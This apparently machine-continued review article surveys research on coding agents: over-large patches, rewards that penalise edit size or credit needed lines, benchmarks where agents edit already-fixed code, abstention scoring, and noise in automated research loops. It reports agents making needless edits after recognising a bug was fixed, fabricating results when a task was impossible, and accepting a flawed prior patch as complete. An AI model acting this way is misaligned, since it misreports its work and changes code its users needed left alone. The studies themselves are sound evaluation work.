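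According to Goel and colleagues, a March 2026 study by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench's tests would not have been merged into the projects. This shows that passing the tests is a poor guide to whether a patch is ready to use. It does not measure over-editing, because a maintainer can reject a patch for many reasons besides its size.

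### Removing the excess afterwards

Goel and colleagues traced each block of unneeded code to the step in which the agent wrote it. They found that 83 per cent of the blocks came from steps in which the agent was writing the fix itself, and only 4 per cent came from debugging. An agent therefore probably couldn't avoid most of the unneeded code by stopping as soon as its tests passed.

Stopping earlier would have made little difference to the share of code that was needed. Goel and colleagues took 3,031 patches where the agent had kept editing after its own tests first passed, and graded the code as it stood when they passed. At that point, 71.0 per cent of the code was needed, compared with 70.0 per cent in the finished patches.

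Goel and colleagues also tried a self-audit. They showed a model its finished patch, or one from a closely related model, and asked it to justify each change and drop any it couldn't justify. In a third method, test-based pruning, a program removed blocks of the patch one at a time and left each one out if the agent's own tests and the project's existing tests still passed. Neither method uses the benchmark's hidden tests for the new behaviour, which a developer would not have. They judged the removals by the stricter check.

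| Method | Patches covered | Unneeded code blocks removed | Removed blocks that were unneeded | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 6,345 | 36% | 66% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's own tests | 2,495 | 67% | 40% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with those and existing tests | 2,495 | 67% | 46% | 89.1% |

Pruning finds more unneeded code, but more than half of what it removes is needed. The wrongly removed blocks mostly handle cases that neither the agent nor the project had tested. Pruning also requires tests that can run by themselves and pass reliably, which ruled out almost two thirds of the patches.

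With both sets of tests, pruning removed about 400 unneeded blocks and broke about 270 working patches, or about 1.5 blocks removed for each patch broken. Few developers would accept that ratio. The self-audit removed 813 unneeded blocks and broke at most 114 patches, or at least seven blocks removed for each patch broken. Developers might accept this if unneeded code takes them long enough to read and they have another way to catch the broken patches.

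The models' choices in the self-audit also reflected, to some extent, what belonged in the project. Among the blocks that weren't needed to pass the tests, models dropped 40.5 per cent of those whose behaviour was missing from the developer's version, but only 14.7 per cent of those whose behaviour was also in that version.

Luo and colleagues trained a separate model to rewrite finished patches more briefly. They attached it to four repair systems, whose patches had on average been 242 per cent larger than the developers'. The rewritten patches were only 4 per cent larger, and in almost every setting the systems resolved at least as many issues as before. When they kept a rewritten patch only if it passed the benchmark's tests, the systems resolved between 23 and 42 more issues each. Developers seldom have this advantage, since it involves a second attempt at every failed task and using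 the benchmark's own tests to choose which attempt to keep. But one of the systems, SWE-agent, resolved 24 more issues even without this selection, so the rewriting itself must have corrected some faulty patches.

### Rewarding small edits

Shortening a model's patches afterwards doesn't change how the model edits. *PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) examined how edits change when developers train a model by rewarding it only for passing tests. During this training, the average edit of a model with 4 billion parameters grew from 3.9 to 8.3 lines, even though each program in the training data had a one-line bug. On new programs, however, the trained model changed slightly fewer lines than the untrained one (13.8 compared with 15.3). This kind of training therefore does not seem to be the only source of over-editing, but it does not reward smaller edits.

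Zhu and colleagues added the size of the edit to the reward. If e is the excess edit distance, a repair receives

0.1 − e if it passes the tests

−0.2 if it fails

A passing repair as small as the known one receives a reward of 0.1. The reward falls to −0.2, the same as for a failure, when the excess is 0.3, and to −0.4 when it is 0.5. A model therefore scores higher by leaving the bug in place than by fixing it with a large rewrite.

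The training procedure compares each repair's reward with the average reward for 16 attempts at the same bug. Suppose 15 attempts fail, each with a reward of −0.2, and one passes with an excess of 0.4, for a reward of −0.3. The average is about −0.206, so the failures are slightly above average and the only working repair is well below it, which means training makes the working repair less likely.

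The penalty did not reduce the number of working repairs. Zhu and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on kinds of bug it had not seen in training. When rewarded only for passing tests, the model repaired 73.5 per cent of the functions, with an average excess of 0.189. With the edit penalty, it repaired 78.2 per cent, with an average excess of 0.050. On real bugs in Java programs, a similar model's average edit shrank from 52 tokens to 35, while its pass rate stayed at about 7 per cent.

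Training a model to imitate minimal repairs was less successful. The model that Zhu and colleagues trained this way repaired 93.2 per cent of the functions with familiar kinds of bug but only 45.8 per cent of those with unfamiliar ones. Its score on a general coding test fell from 32.6 to 17.7 per cent, while the model trained with the edit penalty scored 33.2 per cent.

The penalty worked partly because a small repair was always available. Even a reward based only on edit size, with no credit for passing tests, produced a pass rate of 77.5 per cent. Outside such a test, the reward would discourage good work:

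- It penalises valid fixes that differ from the known one. The check of 100 high-excess repairs found 17 of these, and an excess of 0.5 would put any of them below a failed repair.
- If the function has a second, genuine bug that the researchers did not inject, the model loses reward for fixing it.
- If developers applied the same formula to whole patches, the model would lose reward for every test it added, although such tests catch some faults that others miss.

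Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, avoid ranking a large working repair below a failure. A failed repair receives 0, and a passing one receives

1 − β × σ(z)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which its edit is larger than the average passing edit for the same bug, σ converts z into a number between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies only once a set share of the attempts pass, so the model first learns to repair the bug. In the best setting that Ke and colleagues report for Python, that share was 80 per cent and β was 0.05, so every passing repair received at least 0.95.

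The researchers measured how often a model's first repair passed the tests with an edit no larger than the reference repair. For a 7-billion-parameter model fixing Python bugs, training on tests alone lowered this share from 61 to 47 per cent, while training with the edit penalty raised it to 82 per cent. The overall pass rate was about 90 per cent with either reward. On Verilog, a language for describing electronic circuits, training on tests alone lowered the share from 37 to 8 per cent, while the edit penalty raised it to 68 per cent.

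This reward has a different weakness, because z depends only on how an edit's size compares with the others. Suppose four passing repairs change 2, 2, 2 and 3 lines. The last one has a z of 1.73 and, when β is 0.05, a reward of 0.958, while the others receive 0.982. If the last repair changes 300 lines instead of 3, its z and all the rewards stay the same. The penalty is therefore the same for one extra line as for 298, even though a reviewer would hardly mind the one line. Ignoring size differences below a set threshold would remove the pressure to save single lines.

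### Rewarding edits that are needed

Zhan and colleagues reward edits for being necessary rather than small. The programs they train on contain injected faults with known repairs. For each fault, the scoring procedure takes the full known repair, replaces the part that fixes this fault with the model's lines, and runs the tests. If the tests pass, it looks for the smallest subset of the model's lines that still fixes the fault, and only those lines earn credit (with a small tolerance for extra ones). The precision, p, is the number of credited lines divided by the total number of lines the model changed.

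For a repair that passes the tests, the reward is then

2/3 + 1/3 × 2p/(1 + p)

A repair scores 1 if every line in it is needed, 0.89 if half the lines are, and 0.68 if only one line in 60 is. A failed repair scores at most 1/3, as partial credit for any faults it fixed, so the model never does better by leaving the bug in place.

They compared this reward with their own version of the penalty that Ke and colleagues use, on programs with one-line bugs.

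| Training reward | 4 billion parameters | 9 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 36.5% passed, 15.3 lines | 41.2%, 13.7 lines | 72.9%, 7.4 lines |
| Passing tests | 55.1%, 13.8 lines | 63.9%, 11.9 lines | 76.3%, 7.9 lines |
| Passing tests, with a penalty for size | 53.3%, 3.7 lines | 59.3%, 3.5 lines | 77.3%, 2.7 lines |
| Passing tests, with credit for needed lines | 55.3%, 3.0 lines | 62.5%, 3.0 lines | 79.3%, 2.6 lines |

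Compared with training on tests alone, adding the size penalty lowered the pass rates of the two smaller models by 1.8 and 4.6 percentage points, but did not lower the largest model's pass rate. Zhan and colleagues think this is because the size of an edit is a weak predictor of whether it works. In the smaller models before this training, the correlation between making a small edit and passing the tests was only about 0.13. A strong model's pass rate suffers less when it learns to make small edits, perhaps because it more often identifies the faulty line.

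Rewarding needed lines also worked better on whole projects. On SWE-bench Verified, the 9-billion-parameter model resolved 32.7 per cent of issues after this training, compared with 28.1 per cent after training on tests alone and 27.1 per cent with the size penalty. Its successful patches changed 29 per cent more lines than the developers' patches, compared with 58 per cent more after training on tests alone and 37 per cent more with the size penalty.

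Luo and colleagues tested the method of Ke and colleagues on whole projects, where it did much worse and resolved fewer issues than each of the four systems they compared it with. But Luo and colleagues had the method write patches from scratch in place of those systems, several of which used much larger models. The result shows that a small model trained on single functions can't replace a strong agent, but not that an edit penalty would harm the agent's own model.

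A reward for needed lines still relies on the tests to determine which lines are needed. In the patches Goel and colleagues examined, more than a third of the code blocks that weren't needed to pass the tests had effects also found in the developer's version. A model trained with this reward would learn to omit such code unless its developers wrote tests for that behaviour or compared the program with a trusted version, as the probes do.

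## Coding agents asked to fix what already works

A penalty for large edits rests on the assumption that the code needs an edit. When a bug report is out of date, the correct response is to change nothing. Gloaguen and colleagues cite an estimate that duplicates can make up as much as 49 per cent of a project's bug reports, and a duplicate may stay open long after someone has fixed the bug. Developers who find the bug gone can save themselves work by stopping, an incentive that agents lack.

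### Reports of bugs that no longer exist

Gloaguen and colleagues built the FixedBench benchmark from 200 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. For each bug, they applied the developers' own fix to the project, then gave an agent the original bug report. The fix was the latest entry in the project's change history, and the agent could run the project's tests. The agent succeeded if it left the executable code unchanged, though it could add tests or edit comments and documentation.

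The five models made unneeded changes in 35 to 65 per cent of cases. Gloaguen and colleagues call this tendency to change code that should be left alone an action bias. The correct response is abstention, which means checking the code and deciding that it needs no change. FixedBench can't fully measure abstention, because an agent that leaves the code alone without checking it also succeeds.

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran a smaller test of the same kind on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Each model attempted each of ten already-fixed tasks five times and submitted an edit in 60 to 90 per cent of its runs. GPT-5 deliberately submitted nothing in 40 per cent of runs. The other models rarely did so, and some of their runs ended without an edit only because they ran out of steps. Ten tasks give only a rough estimate, and Mehta seems to have counted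 any non-empty patch as an edit, including patches that FixedBench would have ignored.

### Agents that find the fix and edit anyway

Gloaguen and colleagues read 50 records of Sonnet 4.6 at work to see what separated good runs from bad ones, and defined ten kinds of behaviour. They then had GPT-5.4 label Sonnet's runs. About 80 per cent of its labels matched a human reader's, and it found 75 per cent of the behaviours the human had found.

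| Behaviour of Sonnet 4.6, given only the bug report | Runs that left the code alone | Runs that edited it |
|---|---|---|
| Checked the change history | 63.8% | 31.4% |
| Reproduced the issue before any edit | 49.2% | 30.0% |
| Stated that the bug was already fixed | 90.8% | 25.7% |
| Added a test | 69.2% | 41.4% |

Sonnet 4.6 edited working code in 70 of the 200 runs. Going by the third row, it had stated in about 18 of these that the bug was already fixed. It fixed a problem similar to the reported one in 87 per cent of the 70 runs, and in 47 per cent it made an edit that did not change the program's behaviour (some runs included both). ETH SRI, the Zurich research group behind FixedBench, describes a run in which the model GLM-5 found that an earlier change had already fixed the reported bug. GLM-5 then mistakenly identified a bug in unrelated code and "fixed" it without checking whether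 the edit had any effect.

In the other 52 or so runs, Sonnet 4.6 never recognised that the bug was gone. Telling it to reproduce the bug first raised the share of runs in which it recognised the fix from 68.0 to 79.5 per cent, but the share in which it left the code alone barely changed, from 65.0 to 65.5 per cent. With that instruction, it therefore recognised the fix and edited the code anyway in at least 14 per cent of runs.

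In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in tasks that an agent could not properly complete, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. An agent running GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 of 64 tasks, but in only 26 did it also stop, give the correct reason and avoid making up a result.

### Permission to do nothing

Gloaguen and colleagues compared four instructions on the 200 fixed bugs. The table shows how often each model correctly left the code alone.

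| Instruction | GPT-5.4 mini | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The bug report alone | 60.5% | 65.0% |
| Edit the code to address the report | 36.5% | 56.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 47.5% | 65.5% |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or report that it is absent | 88.5% | 80.5% |

The third instruction made GPT-5.4 mini worse, perhaps because it still ended with an order to fix the issue. The fourth added that if the issue was not present, the agent should "report that and don't make changes". With this addition, Sonnet 4.6 recognised the existing fix about as often as under the third instruction (81.0 per cent of runs), but when it did, it now almost always left the code unchanged.

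GPT-5.4 mini scored much lower in an earlier experiment by ETH SRI, which included smaller and newer projects. The model left the code alone in 24 per cent of cases when given only the report, 30 per cent when told to reproduce the bug first, and 77 per cent when also allowed to abstain. The instruction to reproduce the bug therefore helped slightly in this experiment but hurt in the later one, while permission to abstain helped a great deal in both. Neither experiment showed that this permission made the models clearly worse at fixing bugs that were still present.

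More reasoning did not significantly change how often GPT-5.4 mini correctly abstained. When Gloaguen and colleagues raised its reasoning effort from the lowest of four settings to the highest, correct abstention rose from 61.5 to 65.8 per cent. The rate was 60.5 per cent in the main experiment, which also used the highest setting, so two runs at the same setting differed by more than the lowest and highest settings did.

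GPT-5.4 mini did somewhat better with better evidence, leaving the code alone in 70.0 per cent of cases when the project already contained a test showing that the bug was gone. When the researchers removed the change history and made the agent set up the software itself, the figure fell to 52.5 per cent. Even then, giving the agent permission to abstain raised it to 85.0 per cent.

### Code that is only partly fixed

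The same permission did harm when the code still needed work. Gloaguen and colleagues took 150 tasks that a weaker model, GPT-5 nano, had tried and failed to solve, and left its faulty patch in the code. Given only the bug report, GPT-5.4 mini wrongly left the code unchanged in 77.3 per cent of cases. With permission to abstain, that share rose to 93.6 per cent, and the share of bugs it repaired fell from 5.3 to 2.9 per cent. The tasks were hard, but GPT-5.4 mini repaired 24.4 per cent of them when it started from the original code.

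Two measures from medical testing describe these errors. Sensitivity is how often the agent changes the code when a change is needed, whether or not the change works. Specificity is how often it leaves the code unchanged when no change is needed.

| Model and instruction | Specificity (bug fully fixed) | Sensitivity (bug partly fixed) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, report alone | 60.5% | 22.7% |
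| GPT-5.4 mini, allowed to abstain | 88.5% | 6.4% |
| Sonnet 4.6, report alone | 65.0% | 29.3% |
| Sonnet 4.6, allowed to abstain | 80.5% | 18.7% |

A simple model shows why one measure tends to fall as the other rises. Suppose an agent sums up its evidence for a bug as a number and edits the code if that number is above a threshold. Across many tasks, the numbers for working code follow a bell curve with an average of 0, and the numbers for faulty code follow one with an average of 1. Both curves have a standard deviation of 1.

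| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 69% |
| 1.0 | 50% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 93% |

Raising the threshold prevents needless edits but leaves more bugs in place. Both measures can improve together only if the agent gets better at telling working code from faulty code. If further checks moved the average for faulty code from 1 to 2, a threshold of 1 would give 84 per cent on both measures. Permission to abstain seems to have worked mainly by raising the threshold.

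The real agents did worse than this model. Given only the report, GPT-5.4 mini edited 39.5 per cent of the fully fixed programs but 22.7 per cent of the partly fixed ones. An agent that edited at random would edit both groups at about the same rate. The two groups contained different tasks, which may account for some of the gap, but GPT-5.4 mini clearly could not distinguish a finished repair from a plausible failed one.

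### Results for later models

FixedBench covers models from early 2026. Studies of later models have measured the same two errors in related tasks, and both errors persist.

In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave five newer models code in which another agent had already attempted the task and declared it complete, although hidden tests still failed. On a set of long programming tasks, GPT-6 Sol succeeded 65.6 per cent of the time when it started from the original code, but only 33.5 per cent when it started from the other agent's work. Across the five models, 59 to 88 per cent of failed attempts ended with exactly the same tests failing as at the start. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash inspected the other agent's changes, ran the project's own tests, which all passed, and submitted the work without changing a file. Eleven hidden tests still failed, all of which the same model had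 passed when it started from the original code.

Agents also still make needless changes. *DoGBench* (2026) asked agents whether a project's documentation needed an update. The documentation needed one in 82 cases and not in the other 35.

| Model | Needed updates missed (of 82) | Needless updates (of 35) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3 | 25 | 76.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 | 18 | 81.2% |
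| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17 | 5 | 81.2% |
| GLM 5.2 | 13 | 6 | 83.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 had the same overall accuracy, with 22 mistakes each, but their mistakes were mostly of opposite kinds. Opus 4.8 missed 13 more updates and made 13 fewer needless ones, so it is the better choice only if a needless update does more harm than a missed one.

An out-of-date instruction can have the same effect as an out-of-date bug report. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026), a file of standing instructions contradicted how the project's code now worked. The agent Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. After the researchers added one sentence to make agents follow the code, Codex CLI did not rewrite existing code to match the file in any run. Claude Code left the existing code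 alone with or without the sentence.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) tested how well models review work by measuring how often they rejected wrong work and correct work. GPT-6 Astra rejected 59.6 per cent of wrong work but also 58.4 per cent of correct work, which is hardly better than rejecting at random. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected only 23.0 per cent of wrong work and 7.8 per cent of correct work. The two models had very different thresholds for rejecting work, but neither was good at telling correct work from wrong work.

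### Whether training and scoring reward action

Gloaguen and colleagues think the action bias probably comes from reinforcement learning on tasks that nearly all need a change. Published methods for building training tasks support the premise. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes training a small coding agent, accepts a task only if some tests fail on the original code and pass with the reference patch. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) applied the same kind of filter to 21,099 candidate tasks and kept 17,861. The filter confirms that the tests detect the bug, but it also guarantees that an agent that changes nothing will fail every task. The leading AI companies don't publish their full training sets, so theirs may include tasks that need no patch.

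The usual evaluations also reward action. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) lists SWE-bench among the popular tests that mark each answer right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining, so any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Counting submitted patches is an even worse measure of performance. GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 of Mehta's runs where a bug was present, but fixed the bug in only 44 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a patch in 70 per cent of runs and fixed the bug in 50 per cent.

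Gloaguen and colleagues did not test their explanation, and there still seems to be no direct test on coding agents. One such test would be to train two copies of a model, one only on bugs that need a patch and the other on a mixture that includes bugs already fixed, then compare how often each edits working code.

The closest experiment is in mathematics. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four small models on problems that all had answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, the refusal rate on unanswerable word problems fell from 30 to 8 per cent. The researchers then replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for replying "I don't know" to those. With this training, it refused 85 per cent of the unanswerable word problems. Its refusal rate also rose from 9 to 99 per cent on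 unanswerable factual questions, which were not part of the training.

The improved model was less accurate than one given ordinary training, scoring 85 per cent rather than 90 on school mathematics and 50 rather than 57 on competition problems. Replacing 1 per cent of the problems had little effect, while replacing half of them lowered another Qwen model's average accuracy from about 55 to 45 per cent. The experiment shows that the mix of training tasks can cause this kind of bias and largely remove it. However, a model can tell that a number is missing by rereading the problem, whereas a coding agent has to investigate a project to learn that a bug is gone.

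A bias towards action also can't explain why agents left most partly fixed code alone. If training had simply taught them to submit patches, they should have edited that code too. One possible explanation is that training tasks nearly always start from code that nobody has tried to repair, which would give agents little practice at judging whether an existing repair is complete.

### A score that gives credit for abstention

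Adding already-fixed bugs to the training tasks would not be enough if the score still depended only on tests. Unchanged code would pass, but so would code with a harmless, needless edit, so the agent would have no reason to leave the code alone. The score has to favor unchanged code, as in the following example.

| What the agent does | Bug present | Bug already fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Submits a repair that works | 1 | not possible |
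| Submits any other edit | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Leaves the code alone and reports no bug | 0 | 0.5 |

Let p be the agent's estimate, after checking, of the probability that the bug is still present. If it can repair 80 per cent of real bugs, an edit succeeds with probability 0.8p, and the expected scores are

edit: 0.8p − 0.5(1 − 0.8p) = 1.2p − 0.5

leave alone: 0.5(1 − p)

Editing and leaving the code alone have equal expected scores when 1.7p = 1, so the break-even probability is about 0.59. An agent that has reproduced the bug and puts p at 0.95 expects 0.64 from an edit and 0.025 from leaving the code alone. If it has found a convincing fix in the change history and puts p at 0.1, it expects −0.38 from an edit and 0.45 from leaving the code alone. With neither the penalty nor the credit, editing would have the higher expected score whenever p was above zero.

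This score also rewards checking. An agent that puts p at 0.5 can expect to score at most 0.25 unless it checks further. If a check always revealed the truth, the agent would average 0.7 on real bugs and 0.5 on fixed ones, or 0.6 overall. Under the usual score, an agent earns nothing for learning that the bug is gone.

The mix of tasks still matters. If more than 41 per cent of the bugs were already fixed, an agent that never looked at the code would score higher by always abstaining than by always editing. Training also needs to include partly fixed code, or the agent could learn to abstain whenever it sees a recent change that mentions the bug.

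A benchmark can pair each task that needs action with a nearly identical one that doesn't, and give credit only when the agent gets both right. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with 263 pairs of tasks such as managing files and bookings. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and the best of 17 models got 59.5 per cent of the pairs right.

Chen and colleagues showed that scoring an agent only on correct abstention can make it worse at tasks that can be completed. They left the model unchanged and searched for better prompts and control software around it. In a set of customer-service tasks, the version selected only for correct abstention solved 9 of 32 new tasks that could be completed, down from 19 before the search. A version selected for both abstention and completion solved 19 and never wrongly abstained on those tasks. Neither search clearly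 improved abstention on new tasks, so the balanced score prevented the drop in completed tasks but did not produce a reliable gain.

The choice of a 0.5 penalty also depends on the project. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that training with a fixed penalty for errors gives a model one fixed threshold. But a needless edit matters more in a payment system than in a prototype. If a needless or failed edit lost 2 points instead of 0.5, the break-even probability in the example would rise from 0.59 to 0.86. A model trained with a range of penalties, each stated in the task's instructions, could learn to adjust its threshold to the stated penalty.

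## Loops told to keep improving a text or a metric

A coding agent can check whether a bug is gone by trying to reproduce it. No comparable check shows that a paragraph is as clear as it can be, or that a trained model has reached its highest possible score. A system told to keep improving either one can always try again, so it needs some other reason to stop.

### Revising the same text ten times

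Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, tested what happens when a language model keeps revising its own work. They had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference, then revise its own revisions, for ten rounds. For each round, they measured the edit distance from the previous version as a share of the text's length.

The average change closely followed a curve. If t is 0 for the first round, 1 for the second and so on, the curve is

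0.0585 × exp(−0.923t) + 0.0070

The first term shrinks by about 60 per cent from each round to the next, but the second stays the same.

| Round | Share of the text changed, according to the curve |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6.6% |
| 2 | 3.0% |
| 3 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.7% |

If the curve held for 100 rounds, the constant term would account for nearly 90 per cent of the editing. The results for individual abstracts also suggest that the model had no consistent stopping point. It returned 47 of the 50 abstracts unchanged in at least one round, but later resumed editing 19 of those and was still changing them in the tenth round.

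The model did this despite instructions to leave a sentence alone if it was already optimal and to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing. Much of the late editing was probably random. A language model normally chooses each word partly by chance. When Wu and colleagues reduced this randomness as far as the settings allowed, the average change in the last round fell from 0.55 to 0.03 per cent, and 46 of the 50 abstracts came back unchanged.

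Wu and colleagues propose stopping after two consecutive rounds that each change less than 2 per cent of the text and alter the word count by less than 3 per cent. With the normal settings, the abstracts reached this state after 2.4 rounds on average, so a program would need four or five rounds to confirm it. The rule is easy to apply, but it measures the size of a change, not its value. Replacing "may reduce" with "reduces" would easily fall under both limits, although it turns a cautious claim into a firm one.

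Another language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared the original, first revision and tenth revision of ten abstracts from the less random runs. It preferred the tenth revision every time, and its average clarity rating rose from 4.0 out of 5 for the original to 4.7 for the first revision and 5.0 for the tenth. Abstracts in those runs first came back unchanged after 2.6 rounds on average, so most of the improvement after the first revision must have come from the next one or two. No human experts rated the abstracts, so similar preferences in the two models could also explain the scores.

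### The autoresearch loop

A loop can do more than polish its own work if it has an outside measure to improve. In 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, a small program that has a coding agent run experiments on a language model. The agent edits the training script of about 630 lines and trains the model for five minutes. A fixed evaluation then measures how many bits the model needs to encode each byte of text it has not trained on. Fewer bits mean better predictions. The agent keeps the edit if the score improves and restores the previous script if it doesn't, then tries another edit.

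Karpathy's instructions to the agent are in a file called program.md. Verdent, a company that makes coding tools, reports that the file includes the words "NEVER STOP", which apply once the loop has begun after the initial setup. Karpathy also tells the agent that a tiny improvement is not worth keeping if it makes the code ugly and complex, and that deleting code without losing performance is always worthwhile. The agent therefore has to consider the complexity a change adds, but the decision to stop is left to whoever started the loop.

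That is reasonable for a loop that runs overnight on one computer. Each failed experiment wastes only a few minutes, but an agent that paused to ask whether to continue would sit idle for the rest of the night.

These loops have produced good results. Schmid (2026), in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption*, reports that Karpathy used one to make his training of a GPT-2-class model 11 per cent faster. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, used one to train a model with 0.8 billion parameters that outscored his earlier model with 1.6 billion. Lütke also applied the method to a codebase that hundreds of people had worked on over 20 years and improved its benchmark results by 53 per cent. The programmer Simon Willison says the project's 974 unit tests made this possible, because they could show when a faster version no longer worked.

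Most experiments fail even in successful runs. In one of Karpathy's runs, the agent kept 15 changes out of 83 experiments, according to a chart reproduced by Garry's List. The programming site freeCodeCamp reports that about 700 experiments produced roughly 20 changes that helped.

### How noise becomes progress

Running the same training script twice gives slightly different scores, because training involves random choices such as the model's starting values. The noise floor is how much a score varies between runs, measured here by the standard deviation. A loop that keeps every change that improves the score will keep some that scored higher only by chance.

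Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect at all. It runs the original script once and each change once, and it keeps a change if its score is the best so far. The first change has an even chance of beating the original. The second must beat two earlier scores, and since all three are equally likely to be the best, its chance is one in three. The expected number of changes kept is therefore

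1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/101 = 4.2

The best score also gets further from the true value as the agent tries more changes. The table assumes the noise follows a bell curve.

| Worthless changes tried | Changes kept on average | How far the best score ends above the true level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 1.6 noise floors |
| 100 | 4.2 | 2.5 noise floors |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 3.2 noise floors |

A chart of the best score so far would show steady progress that gradually slowed, which is also what real progress tends to look like.

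Luck alone does not explain Karpathy's results. It would produce about four kept changes in 83 experiments and about six in 700, compared with the reported 15 and 20. But we can't tell from the count which of the 15 were lucky, and every lucky change stays in the script as code that somebody may later have to understand.

A lucky score also makes the loop more likely to reject good changes. If the best score is 2.5 noise floors above the true level, a change with a real gain of one noise floor needs another 1.5 noise floors of luck to beat it. The chance of that is about 7 per cent, so the loop will usually discard the change.

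### Second runs and fresh seeds

Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, describe a team of agents that share one best version of a program and test improvements to it. They call the damage from lucky scores "champion pollution", since every later experiment builds on the current champion. Their remedy has three cases:

- If a change improves the score by more than twice the noise floor, it becomes the new champion.
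- If the improvement is smaller, the agent runs the change again with a different seed, a number that determines the program's random choices. The change becomes the champion only if both runs beat the old one.
- If the score does not improve, the agent discards the change.

The system estimates the noise floor from changes it has run twice. The difference d between two independent runs has twice the variance of a single run, so the estimate is the square root of the average of d²/2. The system uses a cautious default until it has three pairs of runs, and stops updating the estimate after five. With five pairs, the estimate is typically off by about 30 per cent.

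The next table shows how often a change would pass this gate, compared with a rule that accepts any improvement. The results depend on how lucky the champion's recorded score was.

| Luck in the champion's score | Worthless change, any improvement | Worthless change, gate | Real gain of 2 noise floors, any improvement | Real gain of 2 noise floors, gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 26% | 98% | 97% |
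| 1 noise floor | 16% | 2.6% | 84% | 73% |
| 2 noise floors | 2.3% | 0.05% | 50% | 26% |

When the champion's score is accurate, a quarter of worthless changes still pass because they beat it twice by luck. The gate is much better at stopping an even luckier score from replacing a lucky one, but it also rejects more real gains when the champion's score is too high. Rerunning the champion occasionally would help with both problems.

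Gao, Fang and Zitnik measured a noise floor of about 0.0007 bits per byte on Karpathy's task. Starting from his original script, their team of agents reached 0.9777 within 50 experiments, while a single agent running autoresearch reached 0.9790. The gap of 0.0013 is slightly less than twice the noise floor, so by the team's own rule it would need a second run. The team's two additional runs ended at 0.9780 and 0.9795, the latter worse than the single agent's result.

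A longer comparison, in which both systems started from the team's best script, gives stronger evidence. The team improved the score from 0.9777 to 0.9730 in 93 more experiments, while the single agent found no improvement in 100. The gain of 0.0047 is more than six times the noise floor, although one of the team's seven accepted improvements was a repeat measurement of the starting script. Both systems had the same number of experiments, but the team used more language-model computation.

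The noise floor also doesn't account for chance differences in which ideas each search tries. When Gao, Fang and Zitnik prevented the agents from reorganising their teams, the best score was 0.9794. They count this as worse than the full system's 0.9777 because the gap is more than twice the noise floor. But the full system's three runs ranged from 0.9777 to 0.9795, so comparing one run of each version can't establish that reorganising helped.

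Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, check for luck after the search instead of during it. Their agent adjusted the training of small networks that steer a spacecraft. In one task, the network had to bring the craft to a target, and the score was the average distance by which it missed. The agent could build on lucky results while it searched, but no result counted until it passed three checks:

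1. The researchers ran the original settings with ten seeds to measure the noise floor. The average miss was 4.04 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.26.
2. They reran the best candidates with ten new seeds and reported the average. A candidate had to beat the original by at least twice the noise floor, and had to be safe with every seed.
3. They undid each of the agent's edits in turn to see which ones mattered.

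The winning settings missed by an average of 0.101 metres, an improvement of 15 times the noise floor. The new seeds also changed which settings won. In a second task, docking without entering a forbidden zone, the best single run scored 0.33, where lower is better. With ten new seeds, that run's settings averaged 0.61. A wider network averaged 0.38 and took first place.

In the third check, more demonstrations and longer training were enough to meet the docking target, so the researchers could drop the other edits. In the first task, four of the nine edits made no clear difference when undone one at a time. Undoing all four together almost doubled the miss, from 0.101 to 0.192 metres, so the researchers kept all four.

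The noise floor may explain why those four edits looked useless. Jain and Linares measured it on the original settings, where scores varied by 0.26 metres, but scores varied by 0.007 metres with the winning settings. An edit could therefore change the average miss by more than ten times the final system's variation and still look like noise. A loop that makes large improvements should remeasure its noise floor as it goes.

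The two methods serve different purposes, and a loop could use both. Rerunning promising changes during the search helps keep the agents from building on changes that scored well by luck, and it takes at most one extra run per change. Testing the finalists with new seeds gives a more trustworthy final figure, but it comes too late to prevent experiments that build on a lucky result.

### Real gains that are too small to matter

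A noise gate tests whether a gain is real, and with enough runs it can confirm almost any gain, however small. If an agent runs each of two versions r times, the standard error of the difference between their averages is the noise floor multiplied by √(2/r). With 800 runs of each version, the standard error is a twentieth of the noise floor, so a gain of a tenth of the noise floor would pass a two-standard-error test. The test doesn't show whether the gain is worth having, just as control limits can show that a process has shifted but not whether the shift is worth correcting.

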